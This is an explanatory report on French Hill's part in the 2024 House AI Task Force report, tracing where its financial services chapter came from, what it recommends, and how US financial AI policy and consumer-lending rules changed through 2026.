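# French Hill and the 2024 report of the bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence

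## The House AI Task Force and Hill's place on it

French Hill, a Republican from Little Rock, won his seat in the US House of Representatives in 2014 and has chaired its Financial Services Committee since January 2025. According to a U.S. Chamber of Commerce biography, he worked for the Senate's banking committee and at the Treasury before founding Delta Trust & Banking Corporation, which he ran from 1999 until its sale to Simmons Bank in 2014.

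In 2024 Hill was one of the 24 members of the House AI Task Force, a temporary group with equal numbers from each party that House leaders had asked to work out what Congress should do about artificial intelligence. The task force published its report on 17 December 2024. The last of the report's 15 chapters is about financial services, which is Hill's field, and he had co-led a separate study of AI in finance for the Financial Services Committee that same year. The evidence that the chapter is his work is still weaker than one might expect, and it is easy to misread because Hill has sat on three different AI groups with very similar names.

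### What the task force was

Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced the task force on 20 February 2024 and each appointed twelve members. The Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024) said the task force would produce a report with guiding principles, recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals, in consultation with the "committees of jurisdiction", the House committees formally responsible for a subject. The members came from twenty of those committees. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI who had founded a video game company, chaired the task force. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had studied computer science, was co-chair.

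The task force could make recommendations, but it could not pass a law or take any of the formal steps towards one. A bill in the House normally goes first to the standing committee responsible for its subject, whose members can amend it and vote to send it to the full chamber. The task force therefore had to wait for the committees to act on its recommendations. Obernolte acknowledged this when the report came out. NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* quotes him as calling the report a beginning that "will only be effective if future Congresses implement some of the recommendations".

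Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, said in a webinar on 27 May 2025 that members had reintroduced all the bills the group favored but that no committee had yet taken one up (Nextgov, *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs*, 2025). Hill was better placed than most of his colleagues to change that. On 12 December 2024, five days before the report appeared, the Republican steering committee picked him to lead the Financial Services Committee (ABA Banking Journal, *Rep. French Hill tapped to chair House Financial Services Committee*, 2024). By mid-January he was running that committee, one of those on which the recommendations depended.

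### Three bodies with similar names

The oldest of Hill's three AI groups belonged to the Financial Services Committee alone. In May 2019, when Democrats held the House, the committee set up two task forces, one on financial technology and one on artificial intelligence. Ripon Advance reported that Hill became ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, of both. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, chaired the AI task force, and Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts chaired the one on financial technology. Ledbetter, Obie and Love (2019), of the law firm Jones Day, wrote that the task forces could hold hearings, conduct investigations and report to the full committee, and that both would expire on 9 December 2019 unless the committee renewed them.

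Hill led the Republican side of the House Financial Services Committee's AI task force for about five months. On 16 October 2019, the committee's top Republican, Patrick McHenry, gave the post to Barry Loudermilk of Georgia and moved Hill to the equivalent position on a subcommittee for national security and monetary policy (House Financial Services Committee, *McHenry Announces Republican Committee Leadership Transitions*, 2019). The committee voted on new Republican rosters on 29 October, and its *Electing Minority Members to the taskforces of the Committee on Financial Services* (2019) lists Hill on the financial technology task force but not the AI one. The AI task force continued into the next Congress and held ten hearings in all. Hill was not a member for most of that time.

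Later summaries leave this out. The House Financial Services Committee's *Chairman Hill Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Promote Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, a 2025 press release that includes Hill's AI credentials, lists him as ranking member of both task forces "in the 116th Congress", which lasted two years. The statement is accurate, but a reader would probably take it to mean more than five months.

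The committee working group is the second body. By January 2024 Republicans had the majority, McHenry chaired the committee, and Hill chaired its subcommittee on digital assets, financial technology and inclusion. On 11 January McHenry and the committee's senior Democrat, Maxine Waters, formed a group of twelve, six from each party, to look at AI in finance and housing. Cointelegraph (2024) named Hill and Lynch, who had led their parties on the financial technology task force in 2019, as the group's leaders. The 2025 press release also lists McHenry and Waters as co-leaders. The group held six roundtables, two with federal regulators and four with companies and consumer advocates, and some of its members visited AI researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Committee staff wrote up the results in July 2024.

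The House AI Task Force came third, about six weeks after the working group. Hill was a member but held no leadership post. The task force and the working group were formally separate and ran side by side for much of 2024. A staff memo for the House Financial Services Committee's *AI Innovation Explored* (2024) hearing mentions the House-wide task force only as one of several "other key initiatives" in Congress. Only Hill and Brittany Pettersen, a Colorado Democrat, appear on both membership lists. Foster, who had chaired the committee's task force opposite Hill in 2019, was on the House-wide task force but not in the working group.

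That overlap is the best structural reason to think Hill influenced the finance chapter. He was the only Republican who could bring what the working group had learned to the task force in person. But this is an inference from two lists of names, and Pettersen or staff could have passed on the same material.

### How the task force gathered evidence

The task force first met in March 2024, in a closed session in Johnson's office. In Fox News' *House artificial intelligence task force chair talks goals, risks for AI*, Obernolte said that some later sessions would also be closed, because he wanted members to feel comfortable asking questions "that might expose a little bit of hesitancy or ignorance". Others would have witnesses and a more formal structure. At the first meeting, members discussed election deepfakes, unfair bias and intellectual property. They also discussed whether the United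 States should have a broad licensing scheme for AI or give more power to the existing regulators for each industry. That question became central to the report and to Hill's own position.

The task force held 25 hearings and roundtables over about ten months, with speakers from industry, civil society and government. Members at congressional meetings usually speak in order of seniority, alternating between parties, but Obernolte dropped that practice. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, told Bloomberg Government that the result was "a pretty collaborative environment" (*AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress*, 2025). In the same article, Darrell Issa, a California Republican, said Obernolte did not push his own conclusions, and Beyer recalled a dinner for the members at the chairman's home on Capitol Hill. These accounts agree across party lines, but they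 are friendly ones from colleagues who had just put their names to a joint report.

The task force report lists these events, including one session on financial services and banking, with four witnesses. The committee working group had held six roundtables, all on finance and housing. Other task force sessions, such as the one on privacy, may well have touched on banks. Judging by these numbers, though, most of what Congress heard about AI in finance in 2024 came through the working group that Hill helped to lead.

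No public record has turned up of a question Hill asked, a witness he suggested or a passage he drafted in the task force's sessions. The closed format explains some of this, but Hill is also missing from coverage that quotes other House members. KTLO's *Arkansas Representative selected for A.I. Task Force* (2024), a local news item on his appointment, quotes Jeffries but not Hill. The Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, a press release from the day of delivery, includes remarks from Johnson, Jeffries, Obernolte and Lieu but names Hill only in the list of members. His absence is not unusual, since most of the other twenty-odd members left no more trace than he did, but without a record, any claim about his influence in the sessions is a guess.

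Late in 2024 Obernolte told Punchbowl News that a draft was about to go out to the task force's members, who would have time to read it before he collected their comments at a meeting (*House AI draft report heading to task force members*). Hill therefore had an opportunity to object to the finance chapter or add to it. The task force then adopted the recommendations unanimously, so Hill was presumably willing to accept the text, though he might have written it differently.

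### The report as a whole

The final report runs to 273 pages, with six appendices after the chapters. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) treats its publication as fulfilling the task force's purpose. The early chapters cover issues that affect the whole government or the whole economy, including the government's own use of AI, data privacy, national security, civil rights and federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The later chapters cover particular sectors: small business, agriculture, healthcare and, last, financial services.

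Each chapter has findings, which describe the current situation, and recommendations to Congress. There are 66 findings in total. The number of recommendations is 85 in the covering letter and 89 in the introduction. The difference is not substantive, but it explains why different totals are in circulation. The Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force* describes an event at which Obernolte spoke of "over 60 key findings and over 80 recommendations" and said that the group had written them to serve as a checklist for later Congresses.

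Beyer and Foster disagreed about how far the report commits its members to particular bills. In the May 2025 webinar, Beyer said that all 24 members endorsed 14 specific pieces of legislation. On the day of release, Foster told FedScoop (*House AI task force releases final report, eyes future work*) that the recommendations were mostly about "flagging issues that Congress may want to consider getting involved in", and that earlier drafts had singled out individual bills more. Both may be right if the members agreed to support a set of bills alongside the report. Foster's description seems the safer guide to the text itself, because he was talking about the document and how it had changed between drafts. General recommendations are also something that 24 people of very different politics can all sign, because they leave the hard choices to whoever writes the bill. In finance, that was going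 to be Hill or someone on his committee.

Several members hoped that the task force would continue after its report. Obernolte wanted the House to turn it into a select committee, which is created for a single subject, because he had found that responsibility for AI was spread over nearly every policy committee. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, wanted much the same. In the spring of 2025, members of both parties were still pressing Johnson to create a successor to the task force, and Nextgov reported that lawmakers did not know whether he would. In the meantime, the Financial Services Committee was responsible for the recommendations on finance.

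### Who regulates finance in the United States

Several federal agencies share financial regulation in the United States. Which of them regulate a company depends on its legal form and what it sells.

Banks have three federal supervisors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, part of the Treasury, charters and oversees national banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the holding companies that own banks and the state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation insures deposits and supervises the state-chartered banks that have not joined. A separate agency, the National Credit Union Administration, regulates credit unions, which are cooperatives owned by their customers.

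The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the stock and bond markets and the brokers, advisers and funds that operate in them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created in 2010 after the financial crisis, writes and enforces rules that protect people who borrow or use other consumer financial products, and examines the largest banks for compliance. States are the main regulators of insurance.

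The finance chapter takes as its starting point the agencies that were supervising financial companies long before the task force existed. If a large national bank uses an AI model to decide who gets a mortgage, the Comptroller's examiners will want to know whether the model exposes the bank to bad loans, and the CFPB will want to know whether it treats applicants lawfully. A credit union that buys the same model will face much the same questions from the National Credit Union Administration. A brokerage that uses a similar model to recommend investments has to satisfy the SEC.

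## What the financial services chapter says and where it came from

The finance chapter takes up pages 221 to 238 of the task force report. It covers seven issues and has six findings and six recommendations to Congress. Much of it describes how banks, lenders and their regulators already use AI. The chapter finds, among other things, that the industry has used AI for decades, that some regulators now use it to check compliance, and that small firms may find it harder to adopt than large ones. The task force wanted existing regulators to keep enforcing existing rules, with more expertise and more room for firms to try new tools, and did not call for a new AI law for finance.

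Much of this comes from two earlier House Financial Services Committee documents. Committee staff published a report in July 2024 on the working group Hill co-led, and Hill signed a letter to the Treasury a month later. The staff report is also the best source of concrete examples of the problems the chapter raises.

The evidence supports the claim about decades of use. According to the House Financial Services Committee's staff report, the Fair Isaac Corporation developed its FICO credit-scoring algorithm in 1989, and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) was using AI to flag suspicious activity soon after the agency was created. Generative AI, which produces text and images, was newer. Many firms told the working group in 2024 that they didn't let customers use it because it sometimes produced false information.

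### Refusals of credit that a lender cannot explain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a bank that turns down a loan applicant to tell the applicant the specific reasons. A bank that uses a machine-learning model to assess car loan applications may not know those reasons if the model combines hundreds of variables in ways that its own developers cannot follow. CFPB officials told the working group in early 2024 that a lender violates the Act if its model leaves it unable to give the reasons, and the task force used the point in its chapter.

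The CFPB had already taken this view in its 2022 circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*. Under the circular, the reasons a lender gives must be the factors its system actually scored. A lender cannot simply tell applicants that they missed a qualifying score, or pick the closest reason on a sample form. If the age of a car counted against an applicant, the lender has to disclose that, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to creditworthiness. Some lenders use a separate technique to estimate afterward which factors drove a model's decision. The CFPB warned that these estimates are approximate and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy.

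A second circular, in 2023, dealt with lenders giving vague reasons for credit decisions. In an example from DS News, a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of data on the customer's spending. "Purchasing history" would probably be too general an explanation, and the lender would need to identify the behavior that led to the cut.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It explained that it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, and that it had less need of guidance because it was cutting its enforcement to what the law strictly required. It also did not think that anyone's reliance on the documents was a reason to keep them, since guidance is generally not binding.

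A bank that refuses a loan is still legally required to give specific and accurate reasons. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) pointed out that the withdrawal did not change the Act, Regulation B, which implements it, or the official interpretations of that regulation. It also found no sign that the bureau had rejected the reasoning of particular documents. But the CFPB position that the task force reported in December 2024 remained official guidance for only five more months, and the bureau has said it will do less enforcement.

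### Biased data in mortgage lending

A lending model learns from past lending decisions. If lenders turned down more people from certain neighborhoods because of racial segregation, the model may learn to treat those neighborhoods as bad risks and reject applicants who live there, even without data on race. Members of Congress and witnesses discussed this danger at the working group's session on housing.

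Witnesses also told the group that AI could make lending fairer. One industry participant said AI models had raised loan approvals by 20 to 40 percent across groups protected by anti-discrimination law, and by 177 percent for Black applicants. At another session, a participant reported approving 40 percent more loans to Black and Hispanic borrowers than traditional credit scores would have allowed. Industry witnesses said the extra lending had not raised risk. These figures come from firms that build or use the models, and the staff report gives neither the baselines nor the default rates behind them. They are some evidence that a model can help lenders reach borrowers whom older scores miss, but weak evidence about lending models in general.

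The law here has changed more than the law on explanations. Until 2026, Regulation B included an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a policy that disadvantaged a protected group, even unintentionally, which lawyers call disparate impact. The test is particularly relevant to AI because a model can produce a discriminatory pattern that nobody intended. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces the test in the regulation back to 1977.

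On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule that removed it. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists two other main changes: a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying and new limits on credit programs for disadvantaged groups. The law firm said the rule would take effect on 21 July 2026 and thought it unclear whether courts would accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. Four organizations have challenged the rule in federal court through the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

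Mortgage applicants keep some of the old protection. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lenders may still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and state law, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act still forbids intentional discrimination, including the deliberate use of a neutral-looking criterion as a proxy for race. But the Fair Housing Act does not cover car loans or credit cards, so borrowers harmed by unintended bias in those products may have a claim only under state law.

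The task force wanted Congress to maintain consumer protections by relying on existing rules and regulators. This is a weakness in the chapter's approach, because those protections can shrink without Congress doing anything, as they did here within 16 months.

### Shared models, money laundering and small banks

Another risk is that firms relying on the same model may all make the same mistake at once. Federal Reserve officials described this to the working group as a "monoculture of models". Committee staff gave the flash crash of 2010 as an example. By their account, trading firms with similar algorithms placed the same sell orders and helped push the stock market down 9 percent in minutes. But according to the headline of the news story they cited, a single trading program started the crash, so it may be a better example of automated systems reacting to one another than of firms sharing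 a model. The worry is still reasonable, because generative models are so expensive to build that many firms will adapt the same few.

The case for AI seems strongest in checks for money laundering. Most banks' monitoring systems in 2024 used fixed rules, such as raising an alert whenever a transfer exceeded a certain amount. A criminal who knows the threshold can stay below it, while honest customers who cross it create alerts that bank staff have to clear. A machine-learning system can instead learn what is normal for each customer and flag departures from that. One panelist told the working group that AI had cut false alarms in suspicious-activity checks by 75 percent. That would save a lot of work, but the figure is hard to judge without knowing how many real cases the system missed, because a system can also reduce false alarms by raising fewer alerts of any kind.

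Banks were also unsure what their regulators would accept, and many hesitated to use a new model without some form of approval. A recent anti-money-laundering law required FinCEN to issue a rule on when banks could replace older systems with newer ones, but FinCEN had not yet proposed it. Criminals were using AI too. Another panelist's firm had seen deepfake attacks (those using faked voices or video) on financial institutions rise 450 percent in a year.

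Small banks have the hardest time with all of this. Many do not have enough transaction data to train a good fraud model, so they use a supplier's model trained on transactions from around the world. That may protect them better than anything they could build themselves, but their staff may not know how the model works or whether someone has corrupted it, and the bank still has to explain it to government examiners. Panelists said that some of the smallest banks, such as community banks with a single branch, lacked the money, technology and staff to bring in AI even through a supplier, which left them much more vulnerable to attack. They also warned that an attacker could break into a small bank and move from there into the systems of its core provider, which runs basic account systems for many banks.

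### The six recommendations

The task force asked Congress to:

- foster an environment in which financial firms can adopt AI responsibly;
- encourage regulators to build up their expertise in AI, and give them the resources to do so;
- maintain protections for consumers and investors;
- consider the merits of regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products or tools under limited or altered rules;
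- support principles-based regulation, which states the outcome a firm must achieve and leaves the firm to choose how;
- make sure that regulations do not keep small firms from adopting AI.

The banking industry had reason to be pleased. ABA Banking Journal's *Congressional task force recommends favorable regulatory environment for AI adoption* (2024), a summary from the American Bankers Association's magazine, opened with the first and last of these recommendations. The list is broad enough that a member of Congress could cite it to support a bill to fund more examiners, or one to relax the rules that examiners enforce.

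### What came from the staff report

Some of the chapter's content comes from the staff report, according to the chapter's first footnote. The staff report summarizes six roundtables that the committee's working group held from January to May 2024. The first two, on 31 January and 6 February, took place before House leaders announced the AI Task Force. Banking and securities regulators attended the first, and the CFPB, the housing agencies and several Treasury offices attended the second. Some agencies said their existing powers were enough without new legislation, while others thought that Congress could help or that gaps might appear as AI spread.

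On 22 March the group heard from an investor advocate and capital-markets firms, including an exchange and a broker-dealer. The 11 April session covered housing and insurance. On 1 May two panels discussed lending, debt collection, customer service and how banks acquire AI systems. The last session, on 16 May, was about national security and illicit finance.

Committee staff drew six "takeaways" from these sessions:

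1. The committee should play a leading role in overseeing AI in finance and housing.
2. It must ensure that regulators enforce existing laws, including those against discrimination, and look for gaps.
3. It should see that regulators have the right focus and tools, and explore whether each needs a chief AI officer.
4. It should continue to consider reforms to data privacy law.
5. It should work with regulators to understand the effect on jobs.
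6. It should ensure that the United States leads the world in developing and using AI.

The chapter repeats several of the staff report's descriptive passages with little change. They include the history of AI in finance, the CFPB's position on unexplained refusals, the account of AI in transaction monitoring, and the explanation of "SupTech", or supervisory technology, which regulators use to check compliance. The Department of Housing and Urban Development, for example, was planning a chatbot to let its staff search nearly 1,000 local housing plans.

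The recommendations overlap much less. None of the staff report's six takeaways mentions sandboxes, principles-based regulation or small firms, so the task force needed another source for half of its recommendations. The body of the staff report describes the difficulties of small banks at length, but staff did not make them a takeaway. The closest staff came to a sandbox was a suggestion that regulators "examine alternative compliance processes, where appropriate".

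### The August 2024 letter

That source was very probably the House Financial Services Committee (2024) letter of 14 August to Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary. The chapter cites the letter, which the committee's Republican leaders wrote in response to the Treasury's request for public comments on AI in finance. Patrick McHenry, the committee's chairman, signed first, followed by the chairs of its six subcommittees: Hill, Andy Barr, Ann Wagner, Bill Huizenga, Blaine Luetkemeyer and Warren Davidson. No Democrat signed, and in several places the signatories wrote on behalf of "Committee Republicans".

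The signatories supported principles-based regulation because it could adapt as technology changed quickly, and wanted regulators to set up sandboxes to observe how AI applications worked and adjust the rules. They favored sectoral regulation, in which the regulator that already oversees an industry also handles AI there, and opposed "horizontal, cross-economy approaches", meaning one set of AI rules for every industry. They wanted regulators to be technology-neutral, applying the same rule whatever tool a firm uses. They also argued that partnerships with outside suppliers helped small banks compete, and that a single standard for firms of every size would stifle competition.

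The chapter repeats much of this wording almost unchanged, along with the letter's argument that technology brings more people into the financial system. The table compares the chapter's recommendations with both earlier documents.

| Task force recommendation | Staff report's takeaways | August letter |
|---|---|---|
| Help firms adopt AI responsibly | No direct equivalent | Yes, in similar words |
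| Build regulators' expertise | Yes | Partly: regulators should stay informed and work with outside experts |
| Maintain consumer and investor protections | Yes, with emphasis on discrimination | Yes, more briefly |
| Consider sandboxes | No | Yes, and more firmly |
| Support principles-based regulation | No | Yes |
| Keep rules from impeding small firms | No | Yes, through rules tailored to each firm |

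The task force softened some of what it took from the Republican letter. The signatories had written that sandboxes "should be established", but the task force only asked Congress to consider their merits. They had also called for an environment in which firms could "reap the benefits" of AI, and the task force added the word "responsibly". One would expect such edits in a text that twelve Democrats also had to accept. Most of the chapter's factual description came from a bipartisan study, but its ideas about how to regulate came largely from the Republican letter.

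### How much of the chapter is Hill's

The letter is the best evidence of a link to Hill because, unlike the overlap in membership lists, it connects him to particular passages. Of its seven signatories, only Hill sat on the House AI Task Force. By signing it, he endorsed the chapter's main regulatory ideas, in very similar words, four months before the task force adopted them.

Signing the letter does not make Hill the author of the similar passages in the chapter, which names no authors. Members of Congress often sign letters that staff have drafted, and six others signed this one, including the committee's chairman. The chapter also cites the letter in its footnotes, so anyone working on the draft could have copied from it. One plausible explanation is that the committee's staff supplied text to the task force or checked its draft, in which case the similarities may owe more to staff than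 to any member. No available record confirms this or rules it out.

The staff report is even harder to connect with Hill personally. Staff wrote it, and their account of the roundtables attributes questions only to "one Member" or "another Member". The opinion that a proposed SEC rule was too broad and could hold back AI may have been Hill's or any of several colleagues'. In the House Financial Services Committee (2024) press release of 18 July announcing the staff report, Hill called himself the working group's co-chair and praised its members for seeking common ground. He said the report showed a commitment to "driving innovation, protecting privacy rights of Americans" and a thoughtful approach. He also mentioned examining AI's effects on existing laws and possible gaps in them, but did not mention sandboxes, principles-based rules or small banks.

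Other members of the task force could also have shaped the chapter. Pettersen or Foster, who both sat on the Financial Services Committee, could have pressed for the consumer protection recommendation, for instance, though there is no record of that either. DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) describes the whole report as a consensus product of the task force's 24 members, and it is safest to treat this chapter the same way. Hill helped lead the study behind much of the chapter's description and signed the letter behind several of its recommendations. His speech to the Ripon Society, a Republican policy group, is a better source for his own views on regulating AI.

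## Hill's case for regulating AI by sector and in steps

The task force put seven principles at the front of its report, and three of them concern how Congress should regulate AI. Under these three, Congress should first ask whether AI has created a new problem or only changed an old one. It should regulate by sector, through each industry's existing regulators. It should also proceed incrementally, passing limited laws that it can revise instead of one comprehensive law.

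Unfair loan refusals are an old problem. Lending law already forbids many of them, and bank regulators can enforce that law when a bank uses an AI model, so Congress may only need to fill a few gaps. But the task force also accepted that AI poses some "truly new" risks, because it can do things that earlier technology could not. It therefore left room for new laws, which matters because the hardest cases for sectoral regulation involve such risks.

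Hill had made a similar argument about finance five months earlier, though he made some parts of it much more clearly than others.

### The quill pen argument

In July 2024, the week the staff report came out, Hill spoke at a breakfast described in the Ripon Society's *Hill Leads Effort to Ensure the Federal Government Helps*. He said that a lender using a machine-learning model has to comply with the same fair lending, fair credit reporting, state insurance and housing laws as a lender using parchment and a quill pen. If this argument for technology-neutral rules is right, existing law already contains much of what people want from AI regulation in finance.

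It's a good answer to anyone who thinks banks can escape their duties by letting a model make decisions, and CFPB officials had told Hill's working group much the same. But the same duty can become harder to meet or enforce, because a bank may be unable to explain what its model did, while a loan officer with a quill pen can explain why she refused a loan.

Existing laws may also miss some of the harm from AI. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) collected fifteen responses, including one from Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights group. She wrote that AI systems can develop "unexpected, and even arbitrary, preferences" as well as repeat historical discrimination. Fair lending law forbids discrimination on listed grounds such as race, sex and age. If a model marks applicants down for a meaningless pattern unrelated to those grounds,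 they may have no claim under that law.

Hill also argued that regulators should let firms experiment. He said the regulators who met his working group had all been "principle-based", which he explained as "they weren't going to stop you from experimenting with AI". That is looser than the usual meaning of principles-based regulation, since a regulator could allow every experiment and still write very detailed rules. Hill seems to have cared most that firms be allowed to experiment. His reason was that he thought AI could raise output per worker on a large scale. He applied the point beyond banks, suggesting that Congress could oversee the Defense Department in the same way.

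The last part of Hill's argument was that a human stays in charge. AI would help a lender or compliance officer work faster but leave the decisions to that person, and firms, "not some anonymous algorithm", would remain responsible for following the law. His view of liability can hold even if his prediction that people will make the decisions is wrong, since the law can hold a bank responsible for a decision that none of its employees reviewed.

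The speech gives less support to the other two ideas associated with Hill, regulating AI by sector and legislating in steps. He described existing duties and friendly regulators, which fits sectoral regulation, but he explicitly endorsed that approach in the letter he signed with six Republican colleagues that August. There is weaker evidence that he favors legislating in steps. He came closest to saying so at a committee meeting in May 2026, when he called for tools that let regulators and innovators "learn together and adapt to rapidly evolving technology", as Mass Insider (2026) reported. He was recommending particular bills at the time, so we can only infer that he prefers this approach in general.

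### "Not ready for prime time"

Hill told the same audience that AI was "not ready for prime time". He said companies wanted a human in the loop because AI made many errors. This was a fair judgment in July 2024, when many financial firms still kept generative AI away from customers.

It is badly out of date now. In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos, a new model from the AI company Anthropic. According to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they wanted the banks to prepare for the greater cyber risk posed by the capabilities of Mythos and similar models.

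AI models still make errors. In November 2026, Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said that developers still struggle to make models "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable" (Reuters, *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, 2026). But the speech was largely about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, such as moving money between accounts.

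According to Hill, companies wanted a human in the loop because the technology was unreliable and they had laws to obey. His argument is harder to sustain as models make fewer mistakes, because companies then have less reason to pay someone to check them. If Hill thinks a person should still make the decision, Congress or a regulator may have to require it. He did not indicate in the speech whether he would support such a requirement.

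### Hill's statements as chairman

Hill applied his argument most directly in a letter of 9 June 2026 to Andrea Gacki, the director of FinCEN. He and Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, were responding to a proposed rule on banks' controls against money laundering. Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026) reports that they put the cost of compliance at about $59 billion a year and complained that compliance produced tens of millions of reports of little value to the police. They wanted FinCEN to finish the rule, raise outdated reporting thresholds, judge banks by results more than by process, and encourage banks to use AI to monitor risk.

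The letter is more critical of regulators than the 2024 speech, in which Hill praised them for not standing in the way of AI. He and Davidson wrote that "all too often regulators have inhibited adoption", either by discouraging AI or by "requiring parallel processes that undermine its commercial rationale". A bank that has to run its old monitoring system alongside the new one pays for both and may not save any money.

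That is a reasonable complaint, but running both systems is also one of the better ways to find out what the new one misses. A bank that switches off its old system on the first day can't compare the two. A time limit on running both would address the objection about cost and still produce some evidence.

Hill's other statements as chairman are mostly broad. At a January 2026 hearing on financial technology, he said regulators should encourage partnerships and cut unnecessary burdens, according to Orrick's *House Financial Services subcommittee weighs in on fintech innovation* (2026). The Ripon Society's *Chairman Hill Charts Path to Year-End Legislative Goals* (2026) puts achievements in housing, digital assets and raising capital, but not AI, at the top of its account of a talk he gave that June.

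Hill's comments on the dangers of AI have mainly concerned its misuse. In May 2026 he spoke in favor of the AI PLAN Act, a bill by Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, and Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat. He said it would have the executive branch plan how to protect the financial system and sensitive data "against the misuse of AI technologies", and added, "We cannot fight a 21st-century threat with 20th-century tools." The committee approved the bill 52–0. No statement by Hill about catastrophic risk from advanced AI has come to light, but that does not show what his position is.

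Hill's committee has cited his membership of the task force when promoting his work, but no public assessment by Hill of the task force's report has turned up, either from its release or later. His views on the report's principles have to be drawn from his speech and letters.

No statement by Hill has turned up on federal preemption either, which became a much larger fight after the task force finished. News From The States reported in 2025 that many Republicans who had supported federal AI rules were arguing for a moratorium on state ones. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) reported that President Trump called for a single federal standard in November 2025 and issued an executive order on it a month later. It also reported that Jay Obernolte, who had chaired the task force, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act in June 2026.

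In his quill pen example, Hill included state insurance rules among the duties that bind a firm using AI, so he evidently assumed that states would go on regulating insurance. The example doesn't show whether he would let them pass rules specifically about AI. NASAA (2025), which represents state securities regulators, warned that a proposed ten-year moratorium could make it harder for states to keep up with AI in finance. State insurance commissioners and securities regulators are sector regulators too, so broad preemption could weaken sectoral regulation while Congress claimed to support it.

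On 15 September 2026, Bessent testified before Hill's committee. *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing* (Williams, 2026) reports that members of both parties were worried about AI. Bessent described Mythos as a step toward artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. He also said that Chinese firms were training their models on the output of closed American ones, and that the United States needed more open-source models, which anyone can download and run (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Hill's chairmanship of the committee is not evidence that he shares Bessent's views.

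### Why sectoral regulation appeals

The best argument for sectoral regulation is that the harm a model can do depends heavily on its use. A false statement from a chatbot may be trivial in a conversation about films but serious in a mortgage application. Bank examiners already understand mortgages and can learn about models, while a single AI regulator would have to learn about mortgages, medical devices and crop insurance as well.

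Several groups praised the task force on these grounds. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, thought relying on sector regulators would make oversight "practical and precise". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation, said the approach suited a fast-changing technology with many uses. Jordan Crenshaw, in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024), found it close to what the Chamber had been asking for, and the American Fintech Council (2024) said it "wholeheartedly" agreed with the recommendations. The Chamber and the Council represent companies that would have to obey any new AI law, so their approval is unsurprising and adds little to the argument.

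Others thought the task force had asked for too little. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called the report "heavily tipped in favor of AI adoption". Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law welcomed its attention to civil rights but wanted comprehensive legislation to follow at once.

### Gaps between regulators

Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a group concerned with children and technology, objected to sectoral regulation itself. She argued that regulating sector by sector, and after the fact, would leave gaps in which "serious, preventable harms" could continue. She also expected it to make the law inconsistent and harder to enforce.

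AI agents are a good test of this approach in finance. Federal banking agencies excluded agents from their guidance in 2026, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction, according to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Barr warned in November that a bank may be unable to tell whether a customer has authorized an agent trying to use the customer's account. Even authorized agents could cause trouble if thousands of them withdrew deposits from a weak bank within minutes, faster than its ordinary safeguards could work.

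Defenders of sectoral regulation can reply that the agencies already have authority over the banks concerned. The agencies chose to leave AI agents out of their guidance, and a single AI regulator might have made the same choice. Congress can also watch for gaps, and Bryan Steil, who chairs the Financial Services Committee's AI subcommittee, drafted a resolution in January 2026 that would commit the committee to doing this. The resolution, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Expressing the sense of the House of Representatives* (2026), would also have the committee look for "ineffective regulations", so the review could lead to either fewer rules or more.

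The reply answers the claim that sectoral regulation must leave gaps, but it is a weaker defense of Hill's version, which depends on regulators being willing to enforce the old duties. The CFPB's withdrawals and rule changes since 2025 give reason to doubt that they always will be. Barr similarly said in November 2025 that he feared the United States would "lower our guardrails" too far (Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Calls for Guardrails as Financial Sector Adopts AI* (2025)).

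### Suppliers outside financial supervision

Most banks will rent the most capable models they use from technology companies that no financial regulator supervises the way it supervises a bank.

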